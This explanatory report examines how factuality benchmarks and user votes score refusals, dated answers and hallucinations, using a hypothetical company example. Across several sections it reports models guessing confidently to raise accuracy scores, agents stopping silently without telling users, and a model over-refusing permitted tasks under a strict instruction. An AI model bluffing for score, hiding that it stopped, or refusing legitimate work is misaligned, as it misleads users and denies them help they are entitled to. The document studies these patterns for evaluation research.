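*CRAG* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) penalizes incorrect answers. Researchers at Meta and universities in Hong Kong and Guangzhou designed the benchmark for systems that look up information before answering. A perfect answer earns 1 point, an acceptable one with minor errors earns 0.5, a missing one earns 0, and an incorrect one loses 1. The average is the system's truthfulness score. When language models do the grading, perfect and acceptable answers both earn 1 point.

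Of the 4,409 questions, 437 are real-time, meaning their answers change within seconds. All but three of these are about finance, such as the price of Costco's shares today. Another 564 have answers that change no more than once a day. A model without search has almost no chance of answering the real-time questions correctly, so its best option is usually to say "I don't know" and score zero points.

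"Missing" covers "I don't know", an apology for not finding the information, an empty reply and a request for clarification. Both Velmora refusals therefore score zero, and the website pointer earns nothing extra. Under the instructions for human graders, an answer is incorrect if it concerns a time window "significantly different from the user's request". Nine months is clearly too old for a share price. Yang and colleagues don't say how old is too old for a chief executive, but the name in the dated answer is also wrong, so a grader would probably take a point off.

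The penalty for wrong answers changes how the models compare. Without any search, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B had almost the same accuracy, 33.5% and 32.3%. But GPT-4 Turbo answered 13.5% of the questions incorrectly and Llama 3 70B 28.9%, so their truthfulness scores were 20.0 and 3.4. FLAN-T5, a small older model, had the lowest accuracy of the eight models tested. It answered 9.4% of the questions correctly and 8.7% incorrectly, and gave no answer to the rest. Its truthfulness score of 0.7 was still higher than the −6.4 of Llama 2 70B, which answered more than twice as many questions correctly.

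Systems with very different rates of wrong and missing answers can also get nearly the same score. Among the commercial products tested with their own search, ChatGPT Plus scored 41.5 and Meta's system 41.4. ChatGPT Plus left 1.9% of the questions unanswered and got 25.0% wrong, while Meta's system left 21.8% unanswered and got 16.0% wrong. Anyone choosing between them for medical or financial questions would need to see both rates.

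Yang and colleagues told the models they tested to answer "in as few words as possible" and to reply "I don't know" if uncertain. These instructions, like those Hu and colleagues used, made the models unlikely to qualify an answer with a date. Benchmark prompts often discourage such answers, which are the hardest to grade.

### The five replies under each set of rules

In the next table's example, B runs the company, the key lists B and, for AbstentionBench, the change happened between the two versions of the key. SimpleQA excludes questions whose answers change over time, so its column shows how its grading prompt would handle this one.

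| Reply | FreshQA, relaxed | FreshQA, strict | AbstentionBench | SimpleQA's grader | CRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | No credit | No credit | Correct abstention | Not attempted | Missing, 0 |
| Refusal with a pointer | No credit | No credit | Correct abstention | Not attempted | Missing, 0 |
| Dated answer, "A" | No credit | No credit | Correct abstention | **Unclear**: not attempted or incorrect | **Unclear**: probably incorrect, −1 |
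| Undated answer, "A" | No credit | No credit | Failure to abstain | Incorrect | Incorrect, −1 |
| Invented answer, "C" | No credit | No credit | Failure to abstain | Incorrect | Incorrect, −1 |

FreshQA's accuracy score is the same for all the replies. The other three benchmarks reward the two refusals or exempt them from penalty, but none gives extra credit for the pointer. None scores the invented answer lower than the undated one, even though C never held the post.

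The dated answer is harder to grade because it names a person for March but also admits that the model doesn't know about December. Graders who look for a name treat it as an attempt, and those who look for an admission treat it as an abstention. Both statements are true, but most of these rules have no grade for a true statement about an earlier date.

The inconsistency is greater if A has kept the job and the key lists A:

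| Reply | FreshQA, relaxed | FreshQA, strict | AbstentionBench | SimpleQA's grader | CRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated answer, "A" | Credit | No credit | Needless abstention | Correct | Perfect or acceptable |
| Undated answer, "A" | Credit | Credit | Correctly answers | Correct | Perfect, 1 |

If A is still chief executive, the undated answer gets full marks everywhere. The dated answer scores lower in FreshQA's strict mode and in AbstentionBench, although AbstentionBench would have rewarded the same wording if A had left. On the earlier assumption about how long chief executives stay, A still has the job in about 86% of such cases. Across many companies, a model that leaves out the date would therefore do better in strict mode than one that includes it, even though its users couldn't tell which answers were old.

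Grading the two statements separately would be fairer. Graders would check whether A held the post in March 2026 and whether the reply makes clear that this may no longer be true. They would need a key with a history of office-holders and dates, like the one Elbadry and colleagues built from Wikidata, and would have to treat the date as part of the answer. They would then also catch a model that says someone who left in 2024 held the post in March 2026, an error that none of the four benchmarks is designed to detect.

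### When the answer key is out of date

All these grades depend on the key being correct. If nobody replaces A with B after the change, the second table applies instead of the first. The undated answer gets full marks even though it is false. A model that searches and correctly names B gets no credit, and loses a point under a penalty like CRAG's. In AbstentionBench, two unrevised keys would both list A, so a model that admits its information may be old would appear to abstain without reason.

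Hu and colleagues found that answer keys do become outdated in practice. They combined 144 questions about fast-changing facts from three benchmarks and manually checked the reference answers while analysing the leading models' errors. Of the errors they found in the keys, 86% arose from changes since the keys were written. In 76% of cases the correct answer had changed, and in another 10% the web page cited as evidence no longer supported it.

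Those percentages are shares of the faulty entries, not of all 144 questions, so they don't show how much of the benchmark was out of date. They do show that, on this kind of question, age causes far more errors in the answer key than careless annotation does. Hu and colleagues kept the original answers when calculating accuracy, so some of the mistakes they counted are errors in the key. Their judge for the FreshQA questions also had instructions not to replace the reference answers with newer facts, which keeps the grading consistent but means the judge will reject a correct update.

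A rough calculation shows how quickly an answer key can go out of date. FreshQA's original test set had 500 questions, including 125 with fast-changing answers and 125 with slow-changing ones. If the fast-changing answers change once a year on average and the slow-changing ones once every five years, at random times, then after six months without an update about 49 of the fast-changing answers and 12 of the slow-changing ones would be wrong. That is 12% of the whole test, which is larger than many gaps between competing models. For comparison, Wei and colleagues estimate an error rate of about 3% in SimpleQA, where the answers aren't supposed to change.

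Vu and colleagues gave every question a date for its next review, promised regular updates and advised researchers to test models soon after each update, but acknowledged that some answers would still go stale in between. Two scores are comparable only if the researchers used the same version of the key. Even then, a model tested months after an update can lose points for giving an answer that is more current than the key's.

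Another solution is to fix the date of each question. Yang and colleagues recorded when each CRAG question was asked and saved web pages from the same time, so the correct answer to a question about a share price doesn't change. Hu and colleagues specified a year for the FreshQA questions. A year isn't precise enough for Velmora Freight, where both A and B held the post in 2026. In such cases, Hu and colleagues' prompt uses the end of the year.

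Adding a fixed date to a question keeps the answer key correct but changes what the benchmark tests. The answer to "Who headed Velmora Freight on 1 December 2026?" will never change, and a later model may have it in its training data. That model can answer without recognising that its knowledge might be out of date, which is what questions about the present were meant to test.

Zhang and colleagues replace the questions instead. They plan a new set every quarter, with test questions from the latest two months of news, and they exclude questions whose answers may change. This keeps the answers out of most models' training data without anyone having to revise old keys. But this approach leaves out questions like the one about Velmora Freight, where the model has an answer that used to be right. Zhang and colleagues say they are working on an extension for facts that change as events unfold.

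## How penalties for wrong answers change the best reply

CRAG deducts one point for a wrong answer, but it could have deducted four or nine. The larger the penalty, the surer a model should be before it names A as the head of Velmora Freight.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *k* points and an abstention earns 0. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the average score from giving it is

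p − k(1 − p)

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which happens when

p > k / (k + 1)

A model should therefore answer if it is more than 50% sure when k is 1, more than 80% sure when k is 4, and more than 90% sure when k is 9. When k is 0, the break-even probability is also 0, so guessing never lowers the score.

For a fact that can change, p depends on whether the model remembers the right name and on whether that person still has the job. If people leave at a constant rate, as in the earlier estimate for chief executives,

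p = r × e^(−t/T)

where *r* is the chance that the model recalls the right name, *t* is the age of its information and *T* is the average time people stay in the post. Take 95% for r and nine months for t. If chief executives stay for five years on average, p is 0.95 × 0.86, or about 0.82. For a post that changes hands once a year on average, it is only about 0.45. The average scores from naming the last known holder are then:

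| Penalty *k* | Probability needed | Five-year post (p = 0.82) | One-year post (p = 0.45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above 0% | 0.82, so answer | 0.45, so answer |
| 4 | Above 80% | 0.09, so answer | −1.76, so abstain |
| 9 | Above 90% | −0.82, so abstain | −4.51, so abstain |

With no penalty, the model should name somebody in every case, even if it has to invent the name. With a penalty of 4, it should name Velmora's chief executive but decline to name anyone for the one-year post. With a penalty of 9, it should decline in both cases.

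This rule gives no credit for including a date in the answer. The dated answer scores the same as the undated one if the grader counts it as an attempt, and the same as a bare refusal if not.

The formula also shows how long an old answer is worth giving. Setting p equal to the break-even probability gives

t = T × ln(r(k + 1)/k)

For the five-year post, this is a little over three years when k is 1, about ten months when k is 4 and about three months when k is 9. So a model with a March 2026 cutoff and a penalty of 4 should still name A in December but decline by the following spring. If its last document about Velmora Freight dates from a year before the cutoff, p has already fallen to 0.67 by December, so the model should decline then.

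### Where the constant rate fails

Many posts don't change hands at a constant rate. An elected president seldom leaves mid-term but may well leave on a known date, so using that date works better than using the formula. A chief executive appointed last month is less likely to leave this year than one nearing retirement age. A five-year average is also a poor estimate for both a founder who stays for thirty years and a troubled company that replaces its chief executive every year.

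People often ask who runs a company because they have heard that something happened there. The chance that its leader has changed is then higher than turnover figures suggest, so a model that relies on those figures will answer too often.

The probe in the Wikidata study by Elbadry and colleagues beat a forecast based on past turnover, but they tested only how well the probe ranks facts. The break-even rule depends on the probability itself, and a method can rank facts well while putting all its probabilities too high.

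### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Most benchmarks report accuracy, which amounts to setting k at 0. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is one reason models keep stating falsehoods with confidence. They compare models to students who bluff in an exam because a blank earns nothing. Suppose one model never states a falsehood and admits uncertainty whenever it is unsure, and a second model differs only in that it guesses when unsure. The second will have higher accuracy because some of its guesses will be right.

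*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, April 2026), a revised version of an earlier paper, includes a short proof that abstaining is never the best choice under right-or-wrong grading. Whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, at least one answer has some chance of earning a point, and an abstention has none.

Kalai and colleagues also checked ten benchmarks used in or as popular leaderboards. Only WildBench gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and its instructions could still lead a grader to give "I don't know" 3 or 4 points out of 10 and a fair reply containing made-up facts 5 or 6.

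Two OpenAI models show how much the choice of score matters. On SimpleQA's questions, they did as follows:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini would score higher if the penalty for each wrong answer were more than about 0.08 points.

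The paper also explains why models produce false statements even before anyone trains them on graded answers. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues prove that a model fitted well to its training text will make up answers at a rate roughly equal to or above the share of those facts that appear in the text only once. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof assumes that everything in the training text is true, so it doesn't cover facts that later change. A's name may appear hundreds of times in the training data, and a model that memorised all of it would still be wrong about who runs Velmora Freight in December.

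The argument about scoring applies to outdated answers, because answering "A" might earn points when abstaining earns none. It shows that the incentive exists, but not how strongly developers respond to it. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it declined almost two-thirds of these questions, which is some evidence that developers can resist the incentive. Three of the four authors work or used to work at OpenAI.

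### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose including the marking scheme in each question, which they call an open rubric. For example, a prompt might give 1 point for a right answer and deduct 1 for a wrong one, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. Like students, a model could then guess when wrong answers lose no points and hold back when they are penalized.

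An evaluator can also avoid negative marks by giving credit for abstaining. If an abstention earns *t* points, a right answer 1 and a wrong answer 0, the model should answer when its probability of being right, *p*, is above *t*. This leads to the same decisions as a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer, so earning 0.75 points for abstaining is equivalent to losing 3 points for an error. Kalai and colleagues used this version in their main experiment because they considered it easier to understand.

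The experiment tested whether a developer would have a reason to adopt a simple safeguard. A model answers a question twice, then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The researchers ran four models on SimpleQA's questions in February 2026, with and without the safeguard. Each cell in the table shows the score without the safeguard, then the score with it.

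| Model | No rule stated, k = 0 | No rule stated, k = 1 | Rule stated, k = 0 | Rule stated, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.43, 0.52 | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.05, 0.28 | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.02, 0.21 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.07, 0.14 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.14, 0.17 |

The safeguard lowered every model's score when the prompt gave no rule and the score was plain accuracy, but it improved every score when the prompt stated a rule. The two results for k = 0 aren't directly comparable, because the researchers changed the safeguard when the rule told a model to always guess. The model then picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, and the small gains for k = 0 come from that second try.

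Even without the safeguard, telling models the rule changed their behaviour. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when the prompt said that abstaining was worthless, so it had been withholding answers that were often right. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%.

The four models generally abstained more as the penalty for wrong answers rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than they would have scored by replying "I don't know" to every question.

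Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state how sure they want a model to be. Someone who asks who heads Velmora Freight doesn't specify a penalty for a wrong answer, and a model that follows a stated penalty may still misjudge an unstated one. The three outcomes they score also don't cover hedges such as "I would guess" or the dated answer.

### Whether models follow a stated penalty

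A model that abstains more often when given a marking scheme may be reacting to the mention of abstaining rather than to the scheme's numbers. Moon's *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (November 2026) separated these two effects in small open models. Its main tests covered 12 versions of four models with three to eight billion parameters.

Moon first gave the models a rule in Kalai and colleagues' wording, with 75% credit for abstaining, and they abstained on 20% of the questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised that to 91%. Raising the credit from 50% to 90% should have made the models more cautious, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

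Individual decisions were often inconsistent too. A model that declines a question when it needs to be 50% sure should also decline it when it needs to be 90% sure. In one version, models broke this pattern somewhere across five thresholds on up to 40% of the questions, although the average was 13.5%.

The models barely used the threshold even when they were told the probability that their answer was correct. Moon gave them this probability in case they couldn't estimate it usefully themselves, showed them their answer and asked whether to give it or abstain. They scored 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when these two had to judge their own answers without being given a probability, changing the threshold moved their abstention rates by only about three percentage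 points.

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, found something similar in commercial models. They removed the right option from 1,118 multiple-choice mathematics questions and told the models they could abstain. On questions it had consistently solved with the right option present, GPT-5-mini picked a wrong option 13.1% of the time with a penalty of half a point and 13.2% with a penalty of two points. Explicitly telling it to abstain if no option was valid helped much more, cutting the figure from 23.5% with the penalty alone to 12.8%. For Gemini 3.0 Flash, the same instruction cut it from 31.2% to 9.1%.

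This is a weaker test of penalties than it looks. If a right answer was still worth four points, as in the main setup, the break-even probability was 11% with the smallest penalty and 33% with the largest. A model that was fairly sure of a wrong option should therefore have picked it under all three penalties.

Together with the *Nature* experiment, these results suggest that stating a penalty has some effect on large models but doesn't make them apply the break-even rule. For old information, a specific instruction such as "Give the date of your information when you name an office-holder" is probably more effective than a stated penalty, because a model can follow it without comparing probabilities.

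Software outside the model can apply the threshold instead. Moon asked each model how likely its answer was to be right, corrected the estimates using questions with known answers, and released only answers above the threshold. The share of questions answered then fell as intended, from 46% at a 50% threshold to 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. But when Moon applied corrections from one set of trivia questions to another, the method could score worse than abstaining on everything. Corrections based on facts that never change would likewise work poorly for questions about who a company's chief executive is.

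### Penalties for systems that search documents

A company can also penalize wrong answers when scoring them, without telling the model beforehand. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) scored three commercial products this way. The products search a customer's documents before answering. The researchers gave each product the same 1,000 documents and asked it 1,000 questions three times. All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which makes one of the products.

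The documents turned out not to contain the answers to 18 of the questions. A product meant to answer only from the documents should decline these questions, so the researchers counted any answer as wrong, even if it was true. Under this rule, if Velmora Freight's files didn't name its chief executive, answering "A" would lose points even if A still had the job.

| Product | Accuracy | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 9 |
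|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.968 | 0.916 | 0.875 | 0.793 | 0.588 |
| OpenAI | 0.948 | 0.925 | 0.904 | 0.862 | 0.757 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 0.866 | 0.840 | 0.815 | 0.767 | 0.645 |

Gemini had the highest accuracy but dropped to last at the largest penalty. It almost never declined to answer, and it gave an answer in 53 of the 54 attempts at questions that the documents didn't cover. OpenAI's product answered in 12 of those attempts and CustomGPT.ai's in 9.

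Much of Gemini's fall comes from the special rule for those 18 questions. Of its 53 answers, 33 were factually correct. If they counted as correct, Gemini would lead when k is 1 and stay ahead of CustomGPT.ai even when k is 9, by about 0.70 to 0.67. The ranking therefore depends on whether a buyer minds true answers that come from the model's memory. A buyer has good reason to mind when the facts can change, because those answers are only as recent as the model's training data.

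### AA-Omniscience and its hallucination rate

The best-known current benchmark that penalizes wrong answers is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from academic and industry sources. Its main score, the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. Right answers add points, wrong answers subtract the same number, and refusals count as zero. The penalty k is therefore 1, so a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure.

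Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all replies that weren't correct, including refusals and partly correct answers. It doesn't give the share of a model's answers that are wrong. Take three imaginary models and 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Refused | Index | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
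| X | 60 | 30 | 10 | 30 | 75% |
| Y | 10 | 20 | 70 | −10 | 22% |
| Z | 80 | 16 | 4 | 64 | 80% |

Y has by far the lowest hallucination rate, although two-thirds of the answers it gives are wrong. Z makes about half as many errors as X but has a higher rate, because it gets more questions right and so has fewer left to refuse. The rate measures what a model does when it doesn't have the right answer, so a user who wants to know how far to trust a reply needs the other columns.

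When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, with Gemini 3 Pro first at 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Accuracy had improved by the time of a later ranking by Artificial Analysis, in which GPT-5.5 answered the most questions correctly (57%), while Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate (17%).

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released version 1.1, which leaves out questions that had become too easy to separate the models. Removing them lowered most scores, so scores from the new version aren't comparable with earlier ones. Across the 86 models covered at launch, the average difference between scores on the public and private questions was only 0.2 points. That is reassuring, because models that had memorised the public questions would have done better on those.

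### Choosing the penalty

The right value for k depends on how bad an error is compared with how useful a right answer is, so no single value would suit every question, and there is no standard one. Kalai and colleagues point out that making up what an acronym stands for does less harm than making up the weight limit of a lift. In the Velmora example, k might be close to zero for someone settling a friendly argument and well above 9 for an agent about to send a contract.

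In the drug recall example, if makers recall one batch in a thousand, "there is no recall" is right 99.9% of the time. Even then, the break-even rule favours declining if a wrong answer is more than 999 times as bad as a right one is good, which is plausible for a faulty blood pressure drug.

The rule also assumes that all abstentions are worth nothing. If an abstention is worth *v* points to the user, answering pays only when

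p > (k + v) / (k + 1)

Giving a refusal even a small value can change the best reply. With a penalty of 4, naming A scored an average of 0.09 points in December. If refusing but telling the user to check the company's website were worth 0.1 points, that reply would score higher than naming A. A bare refusal may have a negative value because it wastes the user's time, and a model would then need a lower probability of being right to justify answering.

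Evaluators don't have to agree on one penalty if they publish scores for several. In the previous table of results for document search products, each buyer can look up the column that fits their own use. Products that tie under one penalty can score far apart under another. With a penalty of 4, Meta's product would score 27 points higher than the OpenAI product it tied with on CRAG. If a benchmark reports the shares of right, wrong and missing answers, readers can calculate the score for any k themselves.

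### Models that refuse everything

A model that refuses every question scores 0 on the Omniscience Index and has a perfect hallucination rate. When the benchmark came out, a score of 0 would have placed about fifth out of 41. In practice, one ranking by Artificial Analysis put MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, first for hallucination rate, at 1%.

A user who really would lose nine points from each error may be better off with no answer than with what these models offer, so the zero isn't unfair. But it can't show whether a model recognises which questions it should refuse. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) solves this by giving agents pairs of tasks. In the first version of one task, the agent must check that relief supplies are available before requesting them. The second version lacks the checking tool, so the agent should stop and say so. An agent gets credit only if it completes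 the first version and stops in the second. Always acting and always refusing both score 0%, and choosing between them at random scores at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%.

The same design would work for questions about the present. A benchmark could pair the Velmora question with one about the year the company was founded, and give credit only to a model that answers the founding question without hedging and admits that its answer to the Velmora question may be out of date.

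Evaluators might also disagree about partial credit, since it could change how the models rank. Liu and colleagues found that in 17.8% of the runs where an agent should have stopped, it took no harmful action but never told the user that anything was wrong. Their main score counts this as a failure. Giving it half credit barely changed the ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.96 between the old order and the new. With full credit, the correlation fell to 0.81. Claude Opus 4.7 dropped from nearly tied for first place to fifth, and Kimi K2.5, which often stopped without telling the user, gained 24 points.

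So modest partial credit doesn't necessarily change a ranking, at least on this benchmark. The result doesn't carry over directly to the dated answer, which, unlike a silent stop, gives the user a name and a reason to check it. Models may also differ more in how often they give dated answers than in how often they stop silently.

Liu and colleagues also tried telling models to be more careful. A strict instruction raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 40.1% to 62.9%, because it had been acting too often, but lowered Claude Opus 4.7's from 59.1% to 51.2%, because it began refusing tasks it should have done. A penalty for errors also pushes a model to refuse more, which helps only if the model was refusing too little.

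### The Refusal Index

*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Refusal Index, which measures whether a model tends to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, regardless of how often it refuses. The index is the rank correlation between a model's chance of refusing a question and its chance of getting that question wrong. It is 1 if the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if the two chances are unrelated.

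Nobody can read those chances off a single reply, so the researchers estimate the correlation in four steps:

1. They ask every question and allow the model to refuse.
2. They repeat the questions it refused, this time telling it to answer.
3. They count how many questions fall into each of four groups: refused or answered the first time, and right or wrong once the model gave an answer.
4. They assume that the tendencies to refuse and to be wrong follow a two-way bell curve, find the correlation ρ that best fits the four counts, and convert it to a rank correlation with (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2).

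Suppose a model would get 40 of 100 questions wrong if it had to answer them all, and it refuses 30. If it would have got 12 of those 30 wrong, the index is 0, because its refusals are no better than random: 30 questions picked at random would include 12 such questions on average. If it would have got all 30 wrong, the index is close to 1.

Pan and colleagues used four prompts to make five models more or less willing to refuse. The Refusal Index varied by about 9% of its average across the prompts, compared with 22% for SimpleQA's combined score and 31% for accuracy. Across 16 models, accuracy explained only about a quarter of the differences in the index. Claude models scored highest, while Gemini and GPT-4.1 models did worse than their accuracy would predict. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

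The Refusal Index ranks models less consistently across tests than SimpleQA's combined score does. Pan and colleagues compared rankings across eight test settings, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. The Refusal Index scored 0.47, compared with 0.90 for SimpleQA's combined score. The index did better only after they removed the effects of accuracy and refusal rates, scoring 0.49 versus 0.39. That supports their claim that it measures something separate from those two rates, but a model's place in the ranking can still change a good deal from one test to another.

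On questions about the present, a model would score better on the index if it refused more often for posts whose holders change frequently than for posts whose holders don't. If the model refuses the Velmora question and then names A when told to answer, the refusal counts in its favour if B has taken over and against it if A has stayed, but this luck averages out over many companies.

The index uses no penalty for wrong answers, so evaluators don't have to agree on one, but without a penalty the index can't show whether a model declines often enough. Two models can have the same index when one declines 5% of questions and the other 60%. Someone choosing a model to answer questions about medicines would need to know how often each one declines.

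## How users and paid annotators rate replies that admit missing data

Without an answer key, users and paid annotators often judge the Velmora replies by things like whether they name someone and how confident they sound. An answer of "A" with no date looks better on both measures than a reply admitting that the model lacks current information.

### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can compare language models for free. A visitor writes a prompt and gets replies from two unnamed models. The visitor can then vote for either reply, declare a tie or mark both as bad, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote and uses the votes to rank models on a public leaderboard.

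Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, used these votes to measure how much a refusal counts against a model. Of 57,477 comparisons, Pasch kept the 49,938 in which the user wrote only one prompt. Pasch sorted the replies into ordinary answers, refusals and disclaimers, and divided the last two into technical and ethical ones. In the example of a technical refusal, a model asked for the current gold price apologises for having no real-time data. In the example of a technical disclaimer, a model says it can't predict Real Madrid's weekend line-up for sure, then suggests a likely one.

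Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand, mostly from comparisons in which a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" suggested a refusal. He then trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on these labels and used it to sort the remaining replies. It correctly classified 88% of the labelled replies that were left out of its training.

A reply that declined the task counted as a refusal even if it suggested an alternative, so both Velmora refusals would be technical refusals. The dated answer would be a technical disclaimer, because it admits a limitation but still gives a name. The undated and invented answers would both count as ordinary replies.

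| Category | Velmora replies | Win | Loss | Tie | Win rate against ordinary replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | Undated, invented | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Technical disclaimer | Dated | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | Bare refusal, refusal with a pointer | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | None | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Excluding ties, technical refusals won about 26% of their comparisons, and technical disclaimers, which admit a limitation but still answer, won about 43%. Weaker models might refuse more often, so Pasch also controlled for the two models being compared, the length of each reply and its similarity to the prompt. With these controls, a technical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 21 percentage points and a technical disclaimer lowered it by 10.

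Pasch reports only three outcomes, so the ties probably include "both are bad" votes. If both models refuse to give the gold price, a tie may mean that the user disliked both replies.

Technical refusals did better than ethical ones, and Pasch suggests that users accept a system's limits more readily than a judgement about their request. Part of the gap may also come from the competing replies. If one model refuses a request on ethical grounds, the other can often fulfil it, but if a question needs live data, the other model usually lacks the data too and can offer only an old or invented figure.

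### Length and wording

Pasch tested whether better wording makes a refusal less unpopular, in part by measuring how similar the reply was in meaning to the prompt. "I don't have current information about who heads Velmora Freight" would score higher than "I'm sorry, I can't help with that". For technical refusals, a one standard deviation increase in similarity was associated with a win rate 2.5 points higher and a loss rate 3.3 points lower.

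Longer technical refusals did not win significantly more or less often, although the same increase in length raised the win rate of ethical refusals by 9 points. A long explanation of why a model has no live data therefore doesn't seem to win many votes. The loss rate of technical refusals was 6.6 points higher when the other reply was one standard deviation longer.

These effects are small compared with the 21-point penalty for refusing. They also don't show whether users value being told where to look. Adding a sentence about Velmora's website would make a refusal longer and perhaps more similar to the question, but Pasch didn't measure such pointers separately and suggests that later studies do so.

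### Limits of the vote data

The models are old. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) uses a public release with the same number of comparisons, 57,477, and counts 64 models in it, all from 2024 or earlier. Many current products would search for the gold price instead of refusing, and newer models may word their refusals better.

Besides missing live data, the technical category includes replies from models that can't open a link, lack a tool or need more context from the user. Users may be more forgiving of a missing gold price than of a model that can't read their file, but the 16% win rate combines all these cases.

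The study also doesn't record whether the winning answer was true. When a refusal loses to a reply that states a gold price, that price may be months old or invented. The voters chose to visit a site for comparing models, and they don't give reasons for their votes.

The classifier's errors probably make the differences look smaller than they are. If it sometimes mistakes an ordinary answer for a refusal, or the reverse, each group contains some replies from the other, which brings their win rates closer together.

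User votes carry some information about quality. *Search Arena* (2025) collected over 12,000 votes on models with web search, and three experts reviewed 100 of the comparisons. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with the users 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random voting. *Search Arena* still treats votes as a measure of user preference, not correctness.

### Why a voter may prefer an outdated answer

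Suppose visitors compare the bare refusal with the undated "A" after B has taken over Velmora Freight. To visitors who don't know about B, only "A" seems to answer the question. If four in five of them vote for "A", and everyone who knows about B votes for the refusal, the refusal wins a majority only when more than 37.5% of voters know about B.

Refusals would lose most votes on this kind of question even if voters looked up every answer. Under the earlier assumption about turnover, A still has the job at 86% of such companies nine months after the cutoff. Voters would choose the undated reply in those cases and the refusal in the other 14%. The preference for undated answers is therefore partly reasonable.

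The gold price is different because a price from March is almost certainly wrong by December. Informed voters would nearly always prefer the refusal to an old price presented as current, so if the old price wins, it is because voters didn't check it.

The dated answer gives the same name as the undated one, so a voter who doesn't expect the name to have changed may see the warning as clutter or a sign of weakness. The warning is useful only if the user acts on it, for example by checking the name before writing to A. By then the user has already voted and can't change the vote after discovering the mistake.

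### Newer votes and other datasets

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, studied 10,000 Arena conversations from June to August 2024. For each trait on a list, the AI model Gemini 2.5 Flash chose which of two replies showed the trait more, and the researchers compared its choices with the users' votes. Their score runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means the trait doesn't help predict the vote.

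| The reply … | Score |
|---|---|
| has more structured formatting | 0.17 |
| is more factually correct | 0.11 |
| makes more confident statements | 0.10 |
| admits its limits or uncertainty more | −0.05 |
| refuses to answer | −0.05 |

The last two scores look small partly because the researchers multiply the strength of a preference by the share of comparisons in which the trait differs. For example, if one reply refused more than the other in a tenth of the comparisons, a score of −0.05 would mean that the reply that refused more won only a quarter of that tenth. The positive score for correctness is some evidence that users notice errors, but it relies on Gemini's labels for which reply was correct.

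Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for traits that affect people's preferences without choosing the traits beforehand. They trained a network to break down the difference between two replies into a few recurring features and had a language model describe each one. They estimated how much each feature changed a reply's chance of winning when length was equal. In Arena votes, refusing the request lowered the win rate by 31 points. In HH-RLHF, a dataset of annotators' choices that Anthropic published in 2022, expressing uncertainty or deflecting instead of answering directly lowered it by 14 points. In data from Reddit, a definitive, unqualified answer raised it by 8 points.

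Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, so their figures provide little direct evidence about questions like the Velmora one. They also found that Arena votes against refusals often favoured toxic content, which suggests that many of those refusals were made for ethical rather than technical reasons.

In one of their Arena results, by contrast, replies that claimed the model could generate images did about 3 points worse than replies saying that it couldn't. The difference is small, but users can easily notice this kind of false claim because no image appears, while a false claim about Velmora's chief executive gives them no such clue.

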